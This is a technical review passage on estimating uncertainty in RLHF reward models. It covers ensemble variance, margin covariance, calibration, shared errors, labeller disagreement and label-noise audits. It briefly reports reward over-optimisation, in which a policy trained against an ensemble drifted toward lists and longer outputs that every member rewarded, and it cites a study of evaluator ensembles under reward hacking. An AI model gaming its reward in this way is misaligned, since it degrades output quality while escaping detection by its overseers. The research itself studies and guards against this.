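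| Estimator | What training fits | Work to score one response | Uncertainty it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | K complete models | K full passes | Epistemic |
| Ensemble of heads | K small networks on frozen features | One full pass, K small ones | Epistemic |
| LoRA ensemble | K adapters and heads | K full passes | Epistemic |
| Dropout before the last layer | One model | One full pass, K runs of the last layer | Epistemic |
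| Bayesian linear head | One set of weights and a matrix | One full pass, one matrix product | Epistemic |
| Mean-variance model | One model with two outputs | One full pass | Aleatoric |

### The uncertainty of a difference

Many implementations report an uncertainty for each response separately. The decision about a pair needs the uncertainty of the margin, and the two are linked by

Var(r₁ − r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) − 2 Cov(r₁, r₂)

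The covariance is positive when members that score one response highly also score the other highly. Suppose an ensemble of four scores the egg answers as follows.

| Member | Score of A | Score of B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation | 1.83 | 1.87 | 0.12 |

Each score is very uncertain, with a variance of 3.33 for A and 3.48 for B. But the covariance is 3.40, so the variance of the margin is 3.33 + 3.48 − 6.80 ≈ 0.01. The members disagree about the constant each adds to every answer to this prompt, but they agree almost perfectly about which answer is better. A rule that added the two variances would treat the pair as highly uncertain and send it to a labeller.

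The Bayesian linear head has a similar problem. If a feature, such as the topic, has the same value in both responses to a prompt, comparisons never measure its weight. Uncertainty about that weight keeps the standard error of a single score large, however many labels the developer collects. Using d in the formula removes this uncertainty from the standard error.

The covariance between the two responses' scores can also be negative. If the ensemble members weight completeness and brevity differently, those that score A higher will tend to score B lower. The variance of the margin is then larger than the sum of the two scores' variances, so a label on the pair is more useful.

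*RewardUQ* deals with drifting constants during training. It uses the centring penalty introduced in *Helping or Herding?*, adding to each member's loss

γ × average over pairs of (r₁ + r₂)²

Perfect centring would change member 1's scores to 0.55 and −0.55 and member 2's to 0.45 and −0.45, leaving the margins unchanged. The standard deviation of each score would fall to 0.06, and the two standard deviations would add up to exactly that of the margin.

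This matters because *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident only if the intervals of the two scores do not overlap. Each interval is the mean score plus or minus β standard deviations. With β = 2, the intervals for the uncentred egg scores overlap almost completely, and the implied preference probability could range from 0.2% to 99.98%. After centring, the intervals do not overlap, and the range is 68% to 77%. The overlap rule never understates the spread of the margin, because the standard deviation of a difference is at most the sum of the two standard deviations, but it can greatly overstate the spread if the additive constants drift.

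*RewardUQ* describes centring as crucial and often overlooked, yet its search for the best settings gave γ = 0 for the heads on three of the ten base models. The penalty also acts only on training prompts, so the constants may still drift on new ones. Taking the standard deviation of the members' margins avoids the problem because the constants cancel. The variance of single scores, however, can include differences in these constants. For example, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten linear heads, with 20,480 weights in total, on a frozen Gemma-2B-IT model. The variance of the heads' scores ranged from 3 to 14 on benchmark responses, although all the heads had learned from the same data. Some of that spread could come from the constants, since the scores were not compared as margins.

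### Comparing the estimators

*RewardUQ* compares the head ensemble, the LoRA ensemble, DPO with dropout and the Bayesian linear head under the same procedure. It starts from two families of models. The Qwen3 models are general language models, tested here from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained further as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods run only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

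The methods are tuned on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and are also trained on a Skywork dataset of 77,000 pairs and a Tulu 3 dataset of 273,000 pairs. They are tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs on chat, safety and reasoning.

Each test prediction is right or wrong and confident or unconfident. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that the model orders correctly with intervals that do not overlap, and the confident-false rate is the share that it orders wrongly with such intervals. *RewardUQ* combines them, together with the overall accuracy a, in a ranking score:

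confident-true rate / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − confident-false rate / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

A model might order 80 of 100 pairs correctly and be confident about 40 of those 80 and 2 of the 20 errors. Its score would be 0.40/0.84 − 0.02/0.36 = 0.42. If a developer had the other 58 pairs checked, 18 of them (31%) would be errors, compared with 20% of the whole set. The check would miss the two errors the model was confident about.

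The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from Skywork raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate, especially for the two methods that use frozen features. When they started from plain Qwen3, those two did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the features during training. Larger models brought diminishing returns. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, since the confident-false rate fell more slowly with size than the confident-true rate rose.

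The Skywork models had already learned from 26 million preference pairs, several hundred times as many as UltraFeedback provides, so much of the benefit of starting from them probably comes from extra preference data. The benefit therefore does not show that a better starting point can substitute for data. A developer working on a specialised topic may not have such a model to start from.

The ranking score also depends on β, which *RewardUQ* sets to 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A different β would change which predictions count as confident, and so could change the order of the methods. β does not affect a rule that labels the most uncertain pairs first, because multiplying every uncertainty by the same number does not change their order. By design, *RewardUQ* evaluated the uncertainty estimates alone and did not use them to select data, so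 its rankings do not show which method would save the most labels.

### What calibration leaves out

*RewardUQ* measures calibration by the expected calibration error. This groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the gap between each group's average prediction and its observed frequency, weighting groups by size. The error stayed below 0.10 for nearly all configurations. A second measure counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds. It generally stayed below 0.04, but rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The smaller models were slightly overconfident on the few pairs for which they gave probabilities far from 0.5.

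A model can trivially reach zero on either measure. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, so exactly half of the labels are positive, and a model that always predicted 0.5 would have no calibration error. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair could never be wrong. Low errors are informative only alongside accuracy and the confident-true rate.

Calibration figures from different studies are also hard to compare. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which trains a reward model to assign a probability to each rating on an ordered scale, reports a calibration error of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 baseline, 10.6% for its own model and 5.2% after further tuning. Like the figures in *RewardUQ*, these come from RewardBench, but they concern whether a response is bad, normal or good, whereas those in *RewardUQ* concern the probability that one response beats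 another. Some reward models have no preference probability to check. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), which tests the calibration of models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, excludes two trained with quantile regression because their scores can't be interpreted in the way the Bradley-Terry formula requires.

Calibration is an average over many pairs, so it can miss errors on individual ones. Suppose a model predicts 73% for 200 pairs. For 100 of them, 96% of people choose the favoured response, and for the other 100 the split is even. The average is 73%, so the model is perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong about the probability for every pair. A labelling rule has to find the individual pairs on which the model is wrong, so it needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that is higher where the model's error is larger.

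### How well disagreement tracked error

Gleave and Irving ran one of the first studies of uncertainty in language reward models, using human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their main model had 417 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and they also tested versions with 117 million and 1.3 billion.

In the active-learning test, the model chose 4,096 comparisons to have labelled from a pool of about 93,000. For each choice, it drew 16 comparisons at random and used the rule being tested to pick one. The first rule picked the comparison with the probability closest to 0.5, and the second picked the one where the members' probabilities varied most. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and took the comparison that this member scored highest. Across five training runs per rule, no rule did significantly better than choosing at random. Later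 studies with other designs have reported gains.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it in place of the human labellers. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from its predictions. Because they knew this model's exact probability for every pair, they could measure each ensemble's error as a Kullback-Leibler divergence and compare it with the variance of the members' probabilities. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They calculated that a correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variation in error. Training each member on a different half of the data made no significant difference.

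The ensemble's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated, as in the example of the 200 pairs. Drifting constants cannot explain the weak correlation, because Gleave and Irving measured variance in preference probabilities, where the constants cancel. They attribute the weak correlation to every member starting from the same pretrained model and staying close to it. The model learns so much in pretraining that fine-tuning needs few labels, but for the same reason the members end up too similar for their disagreement to be very useful. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several models separately, and speculate from the trend that an ensemble of thousands might also suffice.

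Melo and colleagues agree that such ensembles give biased estimates of uncertainty, but add that choosing many pairs before retraining leads to redundant batches. Redundancy may well have contributed to the failed active-learning test, although drawing 16 candidates at random each time should have limited it. It cannot explain the weak correlation with error, since that experiment involved no selection. Poor uncertainty estimates therefore seem to be at least part of the reason the test failed.

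The result covers only one narrow task, on which random selection may be hard to beat. Another reward model stood in for the labellers, so the test could not detect any mistakes that model shared with the ensembles.

### Errors that every member shares

*Helping or Herding?* tested the explanation about pretraining by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. It then fine-tuned each model as a reward model with five different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less.

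Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed much more about new responses. When two of them each picked the best of 16 responses to a prompt, they chose different ones more than half the time. A response that one model rated highly also got high scores from models with the same pretraining, but clearly lower scores from models with different pretraining. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore shows too little disagreement, as Gleave and Irving had suspected.

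Pretraining the ensemble's members separately helped slightly. On the Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the response chosen by a single reward model higher than an ordinary response 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining chose the response, and to 90% when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately.

All members of the ensemble still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble on a dialogue task, about half of the language model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them could not be used to detect the problem. *Helping or Herding?* notes that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the decision boundary but too little of it far from the training data, where all members may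 extrapolate in the same wrong direction. It says Monte Carlo dropout is likely to have the same weakness.

In estimators that need less compute, the members have more in common than the members of these ensembles did. Heads on a frozen model share all their features, and LoRA adapters share their pretrained weights. If the members also started from Skywork, as they do in the best configurations in *RewardUQ*, they would share its earlier preference training and any errors in it.

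Even an ensemble of models from different developers may share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, but also between models that were individually more accurate. The study tested language models answering questions, and reward models could behave differently, but the finding suggests that better models may make less diverse ensembles.

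Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. They split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u that is its own. If these parts are independent and there are K members, then

variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (K − 1)/K

The shared part of the error does not appear in the second formula, and adding members does not reduce it in the first. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, then K members are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. In an audit of reward models from several families, Afrin and Shihab found that four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true number may be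 somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another reward model, and they show that a reference model's mistakes look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error that all members share. In the egg example, the four members put A ahead by 0.9 to 1.1. A may be better by 1, or B may be better by 0.5 while all four members overrate A, the longer answer, by 1.5. The scores and the disagreement would be the same in both cases. Low disagreement shows that more training of the same kind would probably give the same answer, which may still be wrong.

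An ensemble's error can only be measured with evidence from outside it, and measuring it precisely takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to put a guaranteed limit on the error of an ensemble's averaged score for mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. They calculate that a useful limit would take around 100,000 pairs.

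A rough check needs far fewer labelled pairs. Suppose a developer draws 200 pairs at random from those on which the ensemble members agree. The members give their favoured response an average probability of 95%, but people choose it in only 80% of the pairs. The standard error would be less than three percentage points, so the 15-point gap would be clear evidence that the members share an error. A developer who labels only the pairs on which members disagree would never collect that evidence.

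## Whether a small margin means that people find the pair close

People may be deeply divided over a small-margin pair, or immediately agree on which response is better. Developers who send such pairs to labellers usually expect people to find the responses close, but a margin near zero has at least four possible causes, and only one is that most people consider the responses about equally good.

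### Four causes of a margin near zero

Two answers to the egg question are nearly tied because they give the same times in different words. Hardly anyone has a real preference between them, and someone who picks the first today may pick the second tomorrow. The model's small margin is correct, and a label adds little information.

A small margin can come from opposed views. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53. Some people want full advice and others want a quick answer. If the two groups are the same size, a reward model that perfectly predicts how often people choose each response will have a margin of zero, even though nobody thinks the responses are equal.

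A margin can be small because the reward model was trained on too little relevant data. For example, two responses might each contain a poem in Welsh, one of which breaks off halfway through a line. A Welsh reader would immediately choose the finished poem, but a reward model trained on almost no Welsh has no basis for scoring them differently.

A margin can be small because the reward model lacks a relevant feature. For example, one answer might say that boiled eggs keep for a week in the fridge, and an equally fluent one might say a month. If the model's features capture style but not food safety, the two scores will be almost the same. Labellers who don't know how long boiled eggs keep may miss the error too.

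The table shows what each kind of check would probably reveal.

| Cause | Same person asked again | Another person | Ensemble | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Often changes their answer | Often disagrees | Members agree on a small margin | Has no clear preference |
| Opposed views | Repeats their answer | Often disagrees | Members agree on a small margin | Cannot settle a matter of taste |
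| Too little data | Repeats their answer | Agrees | Members disagree | Agrees with the labellers |
| Missing feature | May repeat a mistake | May make the same mistake | Members agree on a small margin | Finds the error |

Asking the same people twice can distinguish a near-tie from opposed views. One more label from a different person cannot, because it contradicts the first label about half the time in both cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using repeated labels to split the variance into a part from people who contradict themselves and a part from people who are consistent but disagree with each other. Ratings of preference strength also help, since people with opposed views can each report a strong preference.

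An ensemble can pick out only the Welsh poems. In the other three cases, its members may all give a margin near zero, and a developer who discards such pairs as ties will also discard the pair with the food-safety error.

### How often people agree

Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers of preference data at 60% to 75%. If two labellers answer independently and each picks response A with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information. Selecting pairs with a high value of that factor therefore means selecting pairs on which a second labeller is more likely to contradict the first. If all pairs were alike, 60% agreement would correspond to a margin of about 1 and 75% agreement to a margin of about 1.8.

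Agreement also depends on the question. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a study in which 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with two people per pair. Each person chose the better-quality response, or neither, and then rated the size of the difference. The two people made the same choice on 59% of pairs and picked opposite responses on 19%. On the rest, only one had a preference.

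The same people also scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev turned these scores into preferences, which matched the person's own direct choice on only 60% of pairs. The pairs people disagreed on most sharply were mostly different under the two formats, and the correlation between disagreement under one format and under the other was about 0.2. Two labels measure a pair's divisiveness very roughly, which would lower the correlation even if divisiveness were a fixed property of the pair. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat closeness as a property of the two texts alone.

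Zhang and colleagues used two datasets with more labels per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses to each prompt and either declared a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the ratings as the preference. They call a pair diverging if people disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

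The table gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones. It is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Dataset | Question | Weighted kappa | Pairs with conflicting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sample (720 pairs) | Which response is of better quality, and by how much? | 0.43 | 19% |
| MultiPref (10,000 pairs) | Which response do you prefer, and by how much? | 0.27 | 39% |
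| HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs) | How helpful is each response, from 1 to 5? | 0.39 | 24% |

The last column does not rank the datasets fairly, because the definitions differ and a pair judged by more people is more likely to have at least one dissenter.

Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length contributed to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses contributed in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that personal taste or different readings of the prompt influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements. These shares are approximate, because they agreed only moderately with one another when sorting pairs into categories (kappa just under 0.6).

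### Margins on pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify divisive pairs. They trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version was trained on the majority label for each pair, and another on every person's label separately. They then recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher. This probability depends only on the absolute margin.

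| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most people reported a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| People diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| People diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

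In the first column, the averages correspond to margins of about 1.3 for agreed pairs, 0.7 for ties and 1.4 for diverging pairs. So a small margin was some evidence that people saw a tie, but not that they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, however, the diverging pairs had slightly smaller margins than the agreed pairs, though larger than the ties.

A probability near 0.8 can be reasonable for a diverging pair, since 0.75 is the right answer when four people split three to one. But the models fail to give a clearly higher probability to pairs on which everyone agrees. A majority vote makes this hard to learn, because a three-to-one pair and a unanimous one get the same single label in the training data. However, training on all the labels lowered the probabilities for all groups without separating the groups much better.

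Zhang and colleagues also tried to find strongly divisive pairs by looking for small absolute margins. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random strongly divisive pair above a random pair of the other kind. Random ranking would score 0.5, and the method did slightly worse. The models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and two larger published reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

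An AI judge would be of little help as the second labeller here, because it can pick a winner as often when people disagree as when they agree. When Zhang and colleagues asked one to compare the MultiPref responses, it named a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones, but for only 42.6% of ties.

### Margins and the strength of preference

Later studies bear on the related question of whether people prefer one response more strongly when the margin is larger. If so, people should state stronger preferences at a margin of 3 than at a margin of 1, and fewer should dissent.

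Even among people, the link between strength and agreement can be weak. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, where annotators rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3 in either direction. It withheld one annotator's judgement on each pair and checked whether the strength of the others' judgements predicted the direction of the withheld one. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher where the others gave strong rather than weak evidence (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). The effect is clearly real, but so small that a model that reproduced people's strength ratings perfectly might still predict poorly whether the next person would agree.

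Models match people better on which response is preferred than on how strongly. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that labels from language models correlated moderately with people's choices but agreed poorly with their ratings of how much better the chosen response was. In robotics, *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compared reward models with detailed human ratings of 1,000 test cases. The rank correlation for its own 4-billion-parameter model was 0.42 when the model scored cases one at a time and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. The robotics figures come from a different kind of task and do not measure Bradley-Terry margins, so they are only indirect evidence about the reward models discussed here.

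A direct test needs many labels on the same pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains AI judges to predict how a group of raters would split, notes that most datasets have too few labels per pair to estimate the split reliably. It used Gemini-2.5-Flash as the rater instead, with ten judgements for each of 1,000 test prompts. These judgements show how much one model's answers vary, not how much people disagree, and a judge trained on them could learn the false decisiveness that Zhang and colleagues observed.

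Agreement among annotators is also an ambiguous measure of how strong their preferences are. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the degree of consensus as a signal of preference strength when training a reward model. An even split then counts as a weak preference, whether the annotators are all indifferent or all care but disagree about which response is better. This distinction doesn't matter for predicting the next label, but it is important to a developer deciding whether to drop the pair, ask what the user wanted, or train separate models for different users.

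### Reward models that output a distribution

One response to this problem is to let the reward model represent the division. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) starts from hidden context, its term for anything that affects a label but is not part of the model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instruction the labeller was following.

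"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that, given unlimited comparisons between all alternatives, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average probability of winning, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This rule reflects how often people prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. The model learns to score answers about the grant lower, although they are very valuable to the minority who need them.

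A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², like the mean-variance models in the previous section. When people prefer A to B, its loss is

loss = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. It can put half the probability on a high score and half on a low one, which a normal distribution cannot do.

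The model learns which responses are divisive from how often they win against different responses. An average response usually beats bad ones and loses to good ones. A response that half the raters love and half hate wins about half the time against both. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with simulated alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative was worth its own number to everyone. Above 0.8, it was worth either double that number or nothing, with equal chance. The distributional models correctly gave high variances only to the alternatives above 0.8. Real preference data has few comparisons per response, so the model has to generalise across responses that are divisive for the same reason.

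For a more realistic test, they used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Labellers chose the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. The models trained on both halves together did not know which instruction applied to which pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues then calculated

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

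A lower value means that hidden context accounts for more of the variation in scores.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², probabilities of fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest on the mixed data, which revealed the conflict. But r² is hard to interpret alone, because a value of 0.53 came from mixed objectives in one version and from a single objective in the other. To notice the drop, a developer would need a comparable dataset without the conflict, and there may not be one if nobody has thought of that conflict.

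The distributions also contained useful information about individual responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues paired a safe response with a harmful one for each of a set of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of the prompts. When they instead ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the distribution over fixed scores, this fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on the helpfulness test fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

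Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their models do not estimate uncertainty from limited data. A high variance is therefore a reason to examine a pair, but not to collect more labels on it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the mean-and-variance approach on real disagreements. With the original loss, the AUROC for finding divisive pairs was 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. But the model ordered only 53.3% and 57.4% of pairs as people had, about 13 and 11 points fewer than a Bradley-Terry model. They then trained the model to predict every annotator's label, including ties and strength of preference, and allowed the scores of the two responses to be correlated. This raised accuracy to the Bradley-Terry level and the AUROC to 0.615 and 0.582. A model that predicted the full spread of HelpSteer2 ratings reached an AUROC of 0.648. These results clearly improve on using the margin,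 but a divisive pair still ranks above a non-divisive one only about six times in ten.

### The cost of asking about close pairs

People are less consistent on pairs they find close. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, asked ten participants to repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) where they had first called one answer only slightly better, and 74% (34 of 46) for the rest. With so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance, but the researchers took it seriously enough to test their models only on pairs with strong preferences.

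The Fisher information already accounts for random inconsistency of this kind, but not for bias. Someone with no real preference still has to choose, and may go by length or layout. The reward model would then learn to favor those features from labels on close pairs, and collecting more of these labels would not average out the bias.

Some acquisition rules try to avoid questions that people cannot answer well. Bıyık and colleagues (2019) developed one for learning rewards for robots in *Asking Easy Questions*. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025) note in *MAPLE* that it maximises mutual information, as BALD does. The rule therefore skips questions that the model predicts will be toss-ups for the person, and favours those that are hard for the model but easy for the person, provided that the model is right about what the person finds easy.

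*MAPLE* deals with difficulty separately. Its system learns what someone wants from a route planner or a household robot, using both comparisons and written instructions. It first ranks pairs by

average of [1 − max(p, 1 − p)]

over the plausible settings of the preference weights. If every setting gives p = 0.5, the pair gets the maximum score of 0.5. If half the settings give 0.1 and half give 0.9, it gets 0.1. BALD would rank these two pairs the other way round, so *MAPLE* begins with a rule that actively seeks out near-ties. A language model then goes down the list, guided by the person's earlier comments on which questions were difficult, and picks the first pair it thinks the person can answer.

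In the route-planning test, people could have answered about 64% of all pairs, according to the simulation, but only 43% of those at the top of the ranking. The language model's check raised this to 58%, still below the rate for random choice. In the household test, the ranking cut the share people could have answered from 46% to about 20%, and the check added only two or three answers over 30 questions. Compared with versions that chose by uncertainty alone, the full system predicted preferences much more accurately for routes and slightly more accurately for household tasks. Mahmud and colleagues did not include random selection in that comparison.

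The check also depends on the language model. It improves on the ranking only if the model's accuracy on answerable pairs and its accuracy on unanswerable pairs add up to more than 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.72 and 0.62 on routes, a total of 1.34, while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.65 and 0.30, a total of 0.95.

All the answers in these experiments came from a simulated person, who gave up when two routes were too similar on the qualities that mattered most to them, such as safety or scenery. Real people may also struggle with pairs that differ greatly, for instance when one route is much safer and the other much more scenic. Mahmud and colleagues leave studies with real users to future work.

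## Whether the margin finds mis-ranked pairs in labelled data

If a labelled pair has a negative margin, the label may be a mistake, the model may be wrong, or the labeller may sincerely disagree with most people. A large negative margin makes a mistake more likely, but how much more depends on numbers that the auditor usually has to guess.

### The chance that a contradicted label is wrong

Suppose that a fraction e of the labels in a dataset are reversed, and that for one pair the model gives probability q to the response marked worse. The recorded label can arise in two ways. With probability q, a careful judgement would favour the response marked worse, and the label must then be one of the fraction e that are reversed. With probability 1 − q, a careful judgement would favour the response marked better, and the label is one of the 1 − e that are correct. By Bayes' rule,

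chance of a reversal = eq / (eq + (1 − e)(1 − q))

| Signed margin | q | Chance if e = 2% | Chance if e = 10% | Chance if e = 39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| −0.4 | 0.60 | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| −1.0 | 0.73 | 5% | 23% | 63% |
| −2.9 | 0.95 | 28% | 68% | 92% |
| −4.6 | 0.99 | 67% | 92% | 98% |

At a margin of zero, the chance that a label is reversed equals e, the overall share of reversed labels, so a near-zero margin is no evidence of a reversal. Each further unit of negative margin multiplies the odds of a reversal by about 2.7. If 10% of labels are reversed, a reversal becomes more likely than not when the signed margin falls below about −2.2.

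Estimates of e vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF at 39%. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) puts it at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers. The 39% estimate is close to the 37% of cases in which the researchers and crowd workers disagreed, so it may well include sincere differences of opinion.

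The rate of reversed labels also varies between pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If labellers reverse only 2% of the labels on clear pairs, a contradiction at q = 0.99 implies a 67% chance that the label is wrong, rather than 92%.

The calculation also assumes that q is calibrated. If the model's margins are twice as large as they should be, a stated probability of 0.95 should be 0.81. With e = 10%, the chance of a reversal then falls from 68% to 33%.

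Checking calibration against more labels from the same source doesn't fully solve this, because those labels contain mistakes too. With 10% of labels reversed, a response that careful judges would prefer 95% of the time wins only 86% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). A model calibrated to the recorded labels would therefore give 0.86, and an auditor who used that figure as q would put the chance of a reversal at 41% instead of 68%. If c is the probability calibrated to recorded labels, the correction is

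q = (c − e) / (1 − 2e)

which again requires knowing e.

Even a perfect model leaves some labels in doubt. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers an auditor who knows a pair's true margin and has one label for it, which has an even chance of being reversed. The best possible rule for deciding whether the label is reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|margin|)), which is 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4. Finding every reversed label among n pairs requires margins of about log n, or 11.5 for 100,000 pairs. Few preference datasets have margins this large for every pair, so an audit based on one label per pair can flag suspect labels but cannot fully correct the dataset.

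### Ten reward models and GPT-4 as referee

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same HH-RLHF pairs, in a different random order for each model, and averaged the ten signed margins for each pair. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on those labels.

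That 25% is not an estimate of the share of mistakes. If two labellers agree 63% of the time and all pairs are equally divisive, each goes against the majority on about a quarter of pairs, even if neither makes a mistake. A model that perfectly predicted the majority's choice would therefore contradict about a quarter of the labels.

Better evidence comes from validation pairs that the models had not trained on. Wang and colleagues sorted these by average margin, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the group with the lowest margins, 54.4% of a group near zero and 95.6% of the group with the highest. This pattern fits the Bayes calculation, since only the labels that the models strongly contradicted appear to be wrong more than half the time. But the lowest group contains only about 3% of the roughly 17,000 validation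 pairs, so its 16.4% agreement is weak evidence about the many pairs whose margins are only slightly negative.

In one strongly contradicted pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. "That's a tough one" is labelled as better than a paragraph of sensible study tips, and the average margin is −5.86. In an ambiguous pair, a user wants a running routine and both responses ask a similar question back, with an average margin of 0.003.

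The value of these figures depends on how accurately GPT-4 judges the pairs. Wang and colleagues report that it agreed with human judges 91% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 93% of the time. However, those judges were comparing the outputs of different trained chatbots, and they agreed with one another far more often than the 63% to 73% that the same paper reports for preference datasets. Their comparisons were probably easier, so the 91% may not apply to the pairs in HH-RLHF.

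GPT-4 may also disagree with a correct label because it applies a different standard. HH-RLHF's labellers judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, while the prompt that Wang and colleagues publish for GPT-4 comparisons asks about both together. If a judge picks a winner as readily when people are divided as when they agree, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, its disagreement with a label does not show whether the label is a mistake or a minority opinion. The reward models and GPT-4 may also favour the same kinds of response, and so contradict the same correct labels.

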